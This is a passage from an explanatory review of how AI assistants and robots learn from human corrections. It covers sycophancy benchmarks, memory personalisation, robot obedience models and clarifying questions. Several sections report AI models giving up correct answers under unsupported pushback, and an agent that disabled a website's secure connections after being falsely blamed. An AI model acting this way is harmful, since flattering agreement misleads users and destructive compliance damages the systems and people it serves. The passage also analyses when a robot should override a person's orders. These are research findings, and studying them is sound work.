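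The kind of pushback mattered as much as the model. On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's switching rate by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Models switched much more on questions where their answers varied from one attempt to the next, as an ideal reasoner would. But Claude Sonnet 5's switching rate also rose by 17.5 points on questions it had answered the same way in all 21 attempts.

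On arithmetic questions, the same pushback had opposite effects on two models. When faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers 51 points more often than its correct ones. Pushback often led it to redo the calculation, and most of the replies that showed working reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any new working. If we only counted reversals, both models would appear to be giving in.

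*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no new information cause models to abandon correct answers but don't repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that such a challenge can prompt self-correction if the model has room to reason before it answers. These results may conflict because more reasoning can help a model fix a wrong sum but not recall a date it never learned.

The newest models resist mistaken corrections better, at least in some subjects. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated student insists that a correct solution to an engineering problem is wrong. GPT-6 Astra still confirmed the solution in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Some failures may reflect weak engineering skills instead of deference, so the benchmark also reports results for only the problems that a model had solved by itself. On those, the proprietary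 models together rejected 12.4% of correct solutions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 25.5%.

An agent that gives in to false criticism can do more damage than a chatbot, because it acts on the criticism. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which someone falsely blames finished, correct work for a later problem. The agent has evidence that supports the work but can't reach the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for those facts. Across 14 models, the agent damaged the work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement was available, then unlinked the certificate from the site and disabled the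 site's secure connections.

Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that required new, checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work. For two models, it reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in these tasks is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would do no damage. The experiment doesn't show how often the rule would block a valid correction.

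### Changes that outlast the conversation

When an assistant stores a preference, the main risk shifts from changing too much to changing in too many places. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the term "over-personalization" for using personal information where it can feel unnecessary, distracting, sycophantic or intrusive. It describes two tests for this problem, OP-Bench, which checks for irrelevant personalisation, repetition and sycophancy, and PersistBench, which checks for memories that leak from one area of life into another. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduced a third test, RPEval, in which assistants must decide whether a remembered preference applies to the request. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), it shows that irrelevant memories can interfere with an assistant's understanding of what the person wants.

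Over-updating can make a learner's output much worse. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, using one description of preferences for every kind of document led to 20% more editing of summaries than learning nothing.

How widely an assistant should apply a preference depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If using "Hi" where it belongs saves the person one edit, and using it where it doesn't belong adds one, the assistant should use it wherever it is more than 50% likely to fit. If a misplaced "Hi" is as bad as three extra edits, because it might offend a client, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

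Training can also spread a lesson beyond its subject. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used direct preference optimization to teach four small open models to keep correct answers under pushback. They tested each model on four sets of questions and measured two rates:

- unsupported yielding: how often pushback without evidence turns a correct answer into a wrong one
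- rational updating: how often evidence turns a wrong answer into a correct one

The training reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also reduced rational updating for at least one of two ways of presenting the evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions but corrected its own errors up to 53.7 points less often. Even without a follow-up message, accuracy changed by between −8.5 and +7.8 points. Training on both goals together still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

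These models were small, and their training examples came from question sets, not from a few corrections by one person. Still, the results show that a model trained not to give in to pressure can learn something closer to "don't change your answer". A developer who tested only the behaviour the training was meant to fix would have missed this.

### When resistance is stubbornness

Shapira and colleagues found the same link in larger models. They added a claim to each multiple-choice question, supporting an answer the model would not otherwise have given. They attributed the claim either to the user or to a credible source such as a textbook. In half the questions, the claim was correct and the model's original answer was wrong.

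| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

An ideal reasoner would respond much more to a reliable source than to an unsupported opinion, but the gap is only 6 points for Opus 5 and 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks far better on a test of sycophancy alone, which doesn't measure how models respond to reliable sources. Instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both opinions and sources. In a separate test, false claims from users had about the same effect whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its answer, so a wish to please the reader is unlikely to fully explain the effect.

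*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for six methods of making models resist a group of scripted peers. The models did better when they could check the answer, so the paper recommends giving them a way to check instead of another instruction to stand firm. That works for facts but doesn't help with the greeting to Priya, because the person's own edits and statements are the main evidence of what they like.

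### Should robots be obedient?

A robot that never overrides a person will repeat all of that person's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out when a robot should act on its own estimate of what the person wants instead. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. The robot doesn't know the person's feature weights but can infer them from the orders. The "autonomy advantage" is the reward it earns beyond what obedience would have earned:

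autonomy advantage = average reward of the robot's actions − average reward of the person's orders

If the robot's model of the person is right, the best policy has an expected reward at least as high as that of always obeying. The robot can always obey, and under this policy it departs from an order only when another action has a higher expected reward given all the orders so far. Its advantage over obeying is zero if the person always gives the best order. If the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more but takes longer to learn what the person wants.

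In the cup example, a careless person (β = 1) who wants only a low cup gets an average reward of 0.66, and a careful one (β = 10) gets 0.997. A robot that has learned the person's reward function gets 1. But if the tilted path ends slightly lower than the level one and the person still prefers the level one, a robot with no feature for tilt will choose the tilted path every time and get 0.5.

| Person | Advantage with the right features | Advantage without a tilt feature |
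|---|---|---|
| Careless (β = 1) | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| Careful (β = 10) | +0.003 | −0.497 |

With the careless person, the robot should act on its own estimate if it is at least 32% sure that its features are complete, since 0.32 × 0.34 = 0.68 × 0.16. With the careful person, it needs to be more than 99% sure, because it has little to gain by overriding someone who is usually right.

Milli and colleagues' simulations, with ten actions and ten features, showed the same reversal. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still gained an advantage, so the researchers recommend erring towards too many features.

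A wrong estimate of β did less harm, at least for a robot that uses whichever weights make the orders most probable, because the error only rescales those weights. This no longer holds when the robot also has prior beliefs about the weights, because β then determines how much the robot relies on the orders relative to those beliefs.

### Dismissing a valid correction

A robot that treats a valid correction as noise may also discount the next one. Take the robot that can model only height preferences and is unsure whether the person's β is 0.1 or 10. A downward push alone makes it 81% confident that the person wants the cup lower. But if the person first pushes the cup sideways, to keep it away from a laptop that the robot has no feature for, the robot concludes that the person is probably erratic. It then learns almost nothing from the same downward push, which leaves it only 54% confident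 that the person wants the cup lower.

A robot that mistakes deliberate corrections for clumsiness can keep repeating the error. The person has to correct the robot again, and if it still can't explain the corrections, it treats each one as further evidence that the person is clumsy. An over-updating robot at least changes its behaviour, which the person can notice and undo.

Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each one, it calculates what it would do if it had seen only that order. If no features are missing, this choice should nearly always match the order, because some set of weights will usually make the ordered action the best choice. If the two often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should continue to obey. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better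 than one without the check, and it did equally well when no features were missing.

### Complying now and generalising later

That initial period suggests a broader policy of complying with each correction immediately but waiting for more evidence before applying it elsewhere. The email to Priya would go out with "Hi" and "Tuesday", while the next draft would use the assistant's usual greeting. Milli and colleagues' robot supports this policy only partly, because it delays acting on its conclusions but starts learning at full speed from the first order.

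The policy separates fixing the present output from learning for later ones. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) draws this distinction for programs that outline objects in images, such as tumours or cells. When a person marks a wrongly labelled area, the mark can repair the current outline, train the program for later images, or both. You can't tell which has happened from whether the program's weights change. BIFSeg adjusts its network only for the image at hand, while MultiverSeg reuses finished examples on later images without changing any weights.

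The tool that is more accurate while people are using it isn't always more accurate afterwards. Sporring describes a study in which five people used two tools to outline organoids, small lab-grown clusters of tissue. CellPose gave more accurate outlines during the work (0.76 against 0.72), but a fine-tuned version of μSAM was more accurate on test images afterwards (0.51 against 0.42).

Sporring also gives a formula for when a correction improves later predictions:

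average improvement = information in the correction − increase in the learner's excess error

Over-updating can cancel the value of good feedback. A learner's excess error is how much worse it predicts than an ideal reasoner with the same evidence. Suppose a correction carries 0.3 bits of information about later outputs, but the update damages other predictions and raises the excess error from 0.1 to 0.5 bits. The average improvement is the information gained minus the rise in excess error, or 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 bits, so on average the learner predicts worse after the correction. An ideal reasoner has no excess error, so on average it can't lose by learning. This formula applies only to log loss.

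Waiting also produces evidence that immediate generalisation would prevent. One accidental deletion of "signed" raised the assistant's confidence that an unsigned contract would do from 10% to 85%. If the assistant keeps writing "signed" in later drafts, someone who doesn't need a signature will delete it about half the time, and someone who does need one will almost always leave it. After five drafts in which the person leaves the word alone, the assistant's confidence falls to 15%. If the person deletes the word from the next draft instead, it rises to over 99%. An assistant that drops "signed" straight away gets neither kind of evidence and has to rely on the person noticing that a word is missing. (The calculation assumes that the person reads the drafts.)

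When a learner is slow to generalise, a person who wants a change everywhere has to make it at least twice, which is a small burden in an email and a larger one with a heavy robot arm. An ideal reasoner that knows little about someone should also learn most from the first few corrections, as Losey and O'Malley's filter does. Being slow to generalise is therefore reasonable when the learner is unsure where a correction applies, but wasteful when the person has made that clear, for example by writing "never email clients on Sundays".

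Immediate compliance is also risky because the assistant carries out slips as well as intended changes. Even if it learns nothing from the deletion of "signed", the email to Priya still goes out without the word. That is tolerable when the result is easy to reverse, as it is here, because Priya can send a second copy of the contract. Immediate compliance is a poor rule when someone wrongly tells an agent to fix a working certificate, because visitors lose their secure connection as soon as the agent complies.

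## Asking what a correction meant

A learner that can't tell whether a change was deliberate can ask instead of guessing or waiting for more corrections. But a question takes the person's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to prevent a larger loss.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person who lowered the cup also wanted the tilt, and a wrong guess costs 10 either way. Its best guess is that they wanted it. That guess is wrong 40% of the time, so guessing costs 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. A perfectly informative answer would save all of that, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than 4. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general rule:

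value of a question = expected result of the best choice after the answer − expected result of the best choice now

Real answers can be wrong. If the person answers correctly 80% of the time, following the answer still leads to an average loss of 2, so asking reduces the average loss by 4 − 2 = 2. If they answer correctly only 60% of the time, asking gains nothing, because the robot would do just as well with its first guess.

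A question is also worth less when one choice is fairly safe. If the penalty is 10 for wrongly tilting the cup but only 1 for wrongly keeping it level, the robot should keep it level, for an average penalty of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The question is then worth at most 0.6, even though the robot is as unsure as before.

An email assistant can use the same reasoning to choose what to ask about. The example below uses the edit to Priya's email and assumes that answering a question takes the person as much effort as making one edit. The 15% comes from the earlier calculation about accidental deletions, and the other figures are illustrative.

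| Change | Assistant's guess | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday" to "Tuesday" | Deliberate | 1% | 20 edits | 0.2 |
| Adding "Hi" | A habit | 50% | 1 edit | 0.5 |
| Deleting "signed" | Deliberate | 15% | 20 edits | 3 |

Only the question about "signed" is worth asking, even though the assistant is least sure about "Hi". Many systems choose the question that would reduce their uncertainty most, here the one about the greeting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises this approach for ignoring how the answer would affect the result.

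Their method, REVOIR, also includes the option of acting now and letting the person correct any mistake. If a wrong guess about the tilt requires only one more push, counted as 1 unit of effort, then guessing adds 0.4 units on average, and a question that takes 0.5 units isn't worth asking. REVOIR uses a language model to propose what the person might want, simulate their answers, and estimate how much better the resulting action would be. On a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. These tests began with ambiguous requests, not corrections.

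For small matters, an assistant can state an assumption instead of asking. OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, recommend this when a question would waste the user's time. They also warn that some wrong assumptions lead to actions that are hard to reverse. The assistant might write "I'll use 'Hi' with Priya from now on" and let the person object.

The assistant may also be able to find the answer in old emails. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate the chance that another search will succeed after k failures:

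chance of success = p × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

Here p is the initial probability that the records contain the answer, and s is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so repeated failures make asking more attractive. Wang and colleagues assign separate penalties to interrupting the person, answering and waiting. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, since the person may reply while the work continues. In 864 simulated cases where three or four tasks competed for one person's attention, their method's penalties were 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes the person's answers are always correct.

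### Corrections with a reason attached

People can also explain a correction without waiting for a question. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), Bahety, Peri and colleagues describe a robot whose supervisor takes over when something is going wrong, fixes it, describes the problem in a sentence and labels the type of correction. One such description is "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The method turns these interventions into rules:

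1. A model that interprets images and text uses the description and the recording to identify the objects involved.
2. The model writes a rule that specifies when the correction applies and how to score the robot's movements.
3. The program tests the rule on every correction with the same label. The score must be worse just before the person took over than while they were in control. If the rule fails, the model revises it.
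4. When the same problem arises later, the robot compares several possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The rule has this form:

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much task progress matters. Suppose a mug should stay 5 cm from a coffee machine, each centimetre short of that adds a penalty of 1, and λ is 0.5. A movement that leaves a gap of 2 cm and has a task penalty of 1 totals 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. A slower one that leaves 6 cm and has a task penalty of 2 totals 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the robot chooses it. The gate is 0 away from the machine, so the rule has no effect there. If the person also tilted the mug while pulling it clear, the description should help keep the tilt out of the rule.

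On three tasks with a real arm and three to six corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-mug task, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% when it was retrained on the person's movements with at least as many corrections. A rule learned from one correction also prevented collisions with a steam handle in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the robot towards the handle.

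Bahety and colleagues didn't test their method without the descriptions, so the results don't show how much the descriptions contributed. They also ran no user study. The test in step 3 can reject an explanation that contradicts the recording, but it will pass a wrong explanation that fits the recording.

Speech can also clarify a push. In a pilot study by Abi Nader and colleagues, twelve expert users spoke while correcting a real robot arm, which learned their preferences more accurately than from pushes alone. In the driving study with 15 non-experts, participants preferred using speech and steering together to using speech alone (p = 0.048) or steering alone (p = 0.022). One participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

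A language model can also try to infer a person's reason when they don't give one. In tests on a real robot arm, *GIFT* inferred from demonstrations that the person wanted to pack art supplies, and it correctly favoured modelling clay, which was not in the demonstrations. Methods that relied on visual features picked up accidental similarities between objects.

With text, the person might add a note such as "new deadline" to the edit. They don't mention "signed", but this is only weak evidence of a slip, because people often explain just one of several changes. If they explain half of their deliberate changes and none of their slips, the assistant's confidence that an unsigned contract will do falls from 85% to 74%.

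### Setting up a more informative correction

A robot can also learn more by changing the situation in which the person corrects it. Losey and O'Malley have their robot choose its starting position, or the layout of a simulated scene, to minimize its uncertainty after the next correction. The robot can calculate that uncertainty in advance because the variance in their Kalman filter doesn't depend on what the person does.

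Suppose the robot's variance for the laptop weight is 1 and the noise variance is also 1. The result depends on h, the effect of that weight on the laptop feature:

| Robot's starting position | h | Variance after the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too far from the laptop for it to matter | 0 | 1.0 |
| Some way from the laptop | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Where a small change of weight alters the route | 2 | 0.2 |

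The robot chose to start between a laptop and a table when it was equally unsure about both, and nearer the table when it was less sure about the table. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, choosing the situation especially helped when the robot already had a good estimate of one preference but not the other.

But a smaller variance doesn't remove bias. To find out whether a tilt was deliberate, the robot should start in a posture from which the person can easily push the cup down without tilting it. If the person tilts it again, that is much better evidence that they want the tilt.

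A robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about, as Merker and colleagues' robot does. Their twelve participants gave new demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

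But the robot also gave the named feature extra weight when learning. When the researchers applied that weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using information about what the person was concentrating on. Hearing the explanation didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and only five of the twelve liked that condition best.

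### Letting people revise what the learner inferred

A learner can show the person its conclusions instead of asking about each correction. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with choices between films and between responses to moral dilemmas. A language model first identified ten features, such as emotional depth, that might explain people's choices. Each participant then made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferred preferences and could keep or remove them, while others could change the strength of these preferences on a five-level scale.

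The program averages these responses to get a starting estimate for each weight. Suppose it infers a preference of strength 0.5 on four occasions, and the person keeps it twice and removes it twice. Each removal counts as 0, meaning indifference rather than a preference for the opposite, so the average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25.

The table shows the model's results with and without this feedback. Accuracy is the share of choices outside the training data that the model predicted correctly. Participants compared the two summaries of their preferences on a six-point scale, where positive numbers mean they preferred the summary that used their feedback.

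| Task and feedback | Change in accuracy | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, change the strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The feedback helped most when the model had seen few choices, which is also when an assistant is most likely to misread an edit. In the third row, however, participants clearly preferred summaries that predicted their choices no better. They may have recognised statements that they had just approved. (The researchers tuned the models for the accuracy test after the study, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same models.)

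When an assistant infers a preference from an edit, the wording of the inference matters. The instructions in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* tell a language model to infer preferences from what the person changed or left alone, and later to "strongly emphasize" them. After the edit to Priya's email, the list of preferences might include "prefers concise wording". The person would probably agree, and would never learn that it came from an accident. If the assistant also showed the evidence ("you removed 'signed'"), they might notice the slip.

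The same display could let the person limit where a preference applies. Next to "greets people with 'Hi'", the options might be this email, Priya, colleagues or everyone. CIPHER's written preferences would suit this kind of display.

### When answers mislead

Someone who never noticed the tilt can't remember whether they meant it. If the robot asks "Why did you tilt the cup?", they may look at the cup and invent a reason. "Should I keep the cup level next time?" is a better question, because the person can answer it without knowing why they tilted it. People also have trouble working out what a robot has misunderstood. Merker and colleagues' participants often focused on the wrong feature after watching the robot's behaviour.

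People can be too quick to agree with an explanation the robot suggests. Suppose it asks "You wanted the cup tilted, didn't you?", and people say yes 90% of the time when they did and 60% of the time when they didn't. If the robot was 60% confident before asking, a "yes" should raise its confidence only to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.24) = 69%. The question is worth 1, half as much as one that people answer correctly 80% of the time. Drawing attention to one feature can also distract people from the others. When Merker and colleagues' robot named a feature, participants controlled the remaining features less consistently, although the researchers had told them that all four mattered.

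People also stop answering questions. In Pranav M R and colleagues' study, 76 people tried to recreate pictures by writing a description and answering up to 15 questions from an assistant. They could stop at any time, and typically answered only three questions per picture, even though they were offered a bonus for good results.

People answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant to recover missing details from simulated users. Participants answered 2.8 of its questions on average, compared with 4.9 from the untrained version, and its pictures were closer to the originals. They also finished about a minute and a half sooner, although the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. But these participants could look at the picture they wanted throughout, whereas someone who has just softened an email to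 Priya may not yet know whether they want to greet her that way next week.
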